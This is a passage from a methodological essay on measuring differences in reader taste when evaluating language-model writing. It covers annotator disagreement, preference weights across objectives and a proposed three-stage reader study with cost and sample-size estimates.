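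General readers also disagreed among themselves, with a κ of 0.08 for the quality of prompted passages, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Yet their preference for AI was too consistent to be chance, so an average can be meaningful even when κ is low. We can't tell from κ alone whether the readers had different tastes, as Chakrabarty and colleagues expected, or were not paying attention. Showing each reader a few pairs twice would help separate these explanations, because a reader with unusual taste will usually repeat the choice and an inattentive one often won't.

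In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), general readers mostly gave flow, clarity and organisation as their reasons, while the experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and particular literary devices. The paper appears to draw on much of the same experiment, so it helps explain the gap but does not independently confirm it.

If the groups attend to different qualities, we can describe each reader by a set of preference weights. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, start from this idea. They write reader j's opinion of text i as

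U_j(x_i) = Σ_f w_jf · x_if

where x_if is the text's value on feature f, such as readability or variety of topics, and w_jf is how much the reader cares about it. In practice they trained a more flexible model for each of 101 readers and used its measures of feature importance in place of the weights. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, gave more importance to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other, mostly experts, gave more to themes, rhythm and changes in emotional tone.

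This fits the reasons readers gave, but expertise isn't the only possible cause. The data came from five earlier studies, each with its own stories and mostly one kind of reader, so the clusters may partly reflect the stories. Four of the studies asked readers to rate qualities such as creativity and coherence separately, and Marco and colleagues added up those ratings to get each reader's overall opinion. This gives the rated qualities equal weight, so the data can't show how a reader would trade one against another.

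### What a majority vote hides

Two groups of readers can give the same scores on every objective and still prefer different replies, because they weight the objectives differently. Suppose everyone scores reply X at 9 for thoroughness and 3 for brevity, and reply Y at 5 and 8. Half the readers put 80% of the weight on thoroughness and the rest on brevity, so they prefer X, while the other half put only 30% on thoroughness and prefer Y.

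| Readers | Weight on thoroughness | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.80 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| Second half | 0.30 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| "Average reader" | 0.55 | 6.3 | 6.35 |

Every reader has a clear preference, but the vote is tied and the average preference is close to zero. Over many such pairs, with the replies in random order, κ for the overall choice would be about zero, the same as if everyone had guessed. If the group that prefers thorough replies grew to 60% of the readers, κ would rise only to 0.04, but a majority vote would pick the thorough reply every time, and the results would not show that the other 40% disagreed.

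Real preference data contains many disagreements of this kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual annotators' choices in two similar datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators favoured different replies on 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. They read samples of these pairs and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

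| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Labelling causes requires judgement, and the researchers agreed with one another at a κ of just under 0.6. Still, length and detail rank first in both datasets, and a steerable model could adjust them.

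Reward models trained on combined labels mostly lose information about annotator disagreement. One model that Zhang and colleagues trained predicts HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for two replies was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, and still 1.34 when some strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other. A language model trained on such scores learns one side's preference as if everyone shared it. The standard release of HelpSteer2 also leaves out the samples with the most disagreement, so anyone studying differences between readers needs the individual annotations that Zhang and colleagues released.

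### Estimating a reader's weights

To recover the two groups in the example, an evaluator needs scores on each objective and a separate overall choice. Reply X leads Y by 4 points on thoroughness and trails by 5 on brevity. If w is the weight on thoroughness and 1 − w the weight on brevity, a reader should choose X when 4w > 5(1 − w), or w is above about 0.56. If a reader chooses X but rejects another reply that leads by 2 on thoroughness and trails by 6 on brevity, their w is between 0.56 and 0.75. Further choices can narrow this range, as long as each reply is better on one objective.

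Real readers are not perfectly consistent, so it is better to fit a probability:

P(reader j chooses A over B) = σ(Σ_k b_jk · (a_k − b_k))

Here a_k and b_k are the two replies' scores on objective k. The evaluator finds the coefficients b_jk that make reader j's choices most likely. If none is negative, dividing each by their sum gives the reader's preference weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a weighted sum in place of a reward model. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of fit to weight benchmark questions so that they reproduce a preferred ranking of models. That fit needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, with preferences supplied by reward models, but estimating two or three weights for a reader takes far less data.

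Suppose the two replies in each pair differ by 1.5 points on each of two objectives, in opposite directions, and a lead of 1 point in weighted score gives a reply a 73% chance of being chosen. For a reader who weights the objectives equally, n choices estimate the weight with a 95% margin of error of about 1.3/√n. With thirty choices, the margin is 0.24, which would be enough to separate the two groups in the example but not to tell a weight of 0.5 from one of 0.6. This rough calculation is a best case, because it ignores errors in the objective scores and assumes the reader's consistency is known.

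Scores on each objective should preferably come from people other than the reader whose preferences are being fitted. A reader who has just chosen a text may rate it higher on every objective, and the fitted weights would then reflect this halo effect rather than how much each objective mattered to the choice. The exception is an objective that people understand differently, such as kitsch, because another person's scores may not describe what this reader sees.

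### A study with readers

Some recent studies collect both overall judgements and judgements of specific aspects of a text. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reports overall win rates alongside ratings for coherence, creativity and engagement. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), reviewers compared 30 blind pairs in random order and answered separate questions about constraint-following and overall quality. A language-model judge agreed with them on 63% of pairs for constraint-following and 40% for overall quality. Because only one reviewer saw each pair, we can't tell whether the disagreements about quality reflect errors by the judge or the reviewers' individual tastes.

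A test of a steerable model could use 100 prompts and have three stages. In the first, five readers compare two replies to each prompt, generated with different objective weights. For each objective, they answer a question such as "Which reply is more thorough?" on a scale from "A, clearly" to "B, clearly". The instructions use the same definitions of the objectives as in training. Readers don't know which model or setting produced a reply, and the replies appear in random order. Coding the answers from −2 to 2 and averaging them gives the score differences required for the fit, and shows whether changing the weights altered the text in ways people notice.

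In the second stage, 50 other readers each make 30 overall choices among the same pairs. They should not answer questions about objectives first, because reflecting on a text changes opinions of it. Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) found in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, a study with 115 readers, that reflection substantially altered both the ratings and the agreement between raters. Some of the 30 pairs should be repeats, and a few should contain a reply that is worse on every objective. A reader who often picks these worse replies is either careless or cares about something the study left out. The evaluator should decide in advance when to exclude a reader.

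The third stage tests whether the adjustable weights are worth having. For each of ten new prompts, readers choose between a reply generated at their own estimated weights and one generated at the average weights. If the model ignores the weights, or readers' weights hardly differ, readers will choose the reply generated at their own weights about half the time. Replacing the average-weight reply with one from a model trained on a single overall score would also show whether separating the objectives was worthwhile.

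The study should report the length of the replies at every setting and how often readers chose the longer one. It should also keep the pairs that divided readers. *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark of serial drama, had five people judge each of 135 pairs and separated the 114 on which at least four agreed from the other 21. Random answers would have produced that much agreement on only about 51 pairs. The 21 divided pairs are the natural place to look for differences in taste.

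### Number of judgements and cost

The three stages require 500, 1,500 and 500 readings of a pair, or 2,500 in total. In the pilot by Klinge and colleagues, readers took about 3.7 minutes for two stories of roughly 500 words each. At four minutes per pair, the 2,500 readings would take about 167 hours. They would cost about $3,300 at the rate of around $20 an hour that Karpinska and colleagues' teachers earned. Expertise added less to the cost of that study than one might expect. Three ratings of each of 200 stories cost $144 from crowd workers, $187.50 from teachers the researchers knew and $262.50 from teachers hired online.

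The number of readers matters as much as the number of judgements. Suppose readers differ in how often they favour their own version in the third stage, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Five hundred choices from 50 readers then give a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The same number of choices from five readers gives a margin of about 14 points, and adding prompts would barely reduce it. Small panels are nevertheless common. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which 39% of papers used between one and five evaluators.

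In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019), five to ten ratings per item were enough to produce stable average ratings for story sentences, but subjects that people disagree about need more. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings. An evaluator with a small budget would do better to test two objectives with 50 readers than five objectives with ten.
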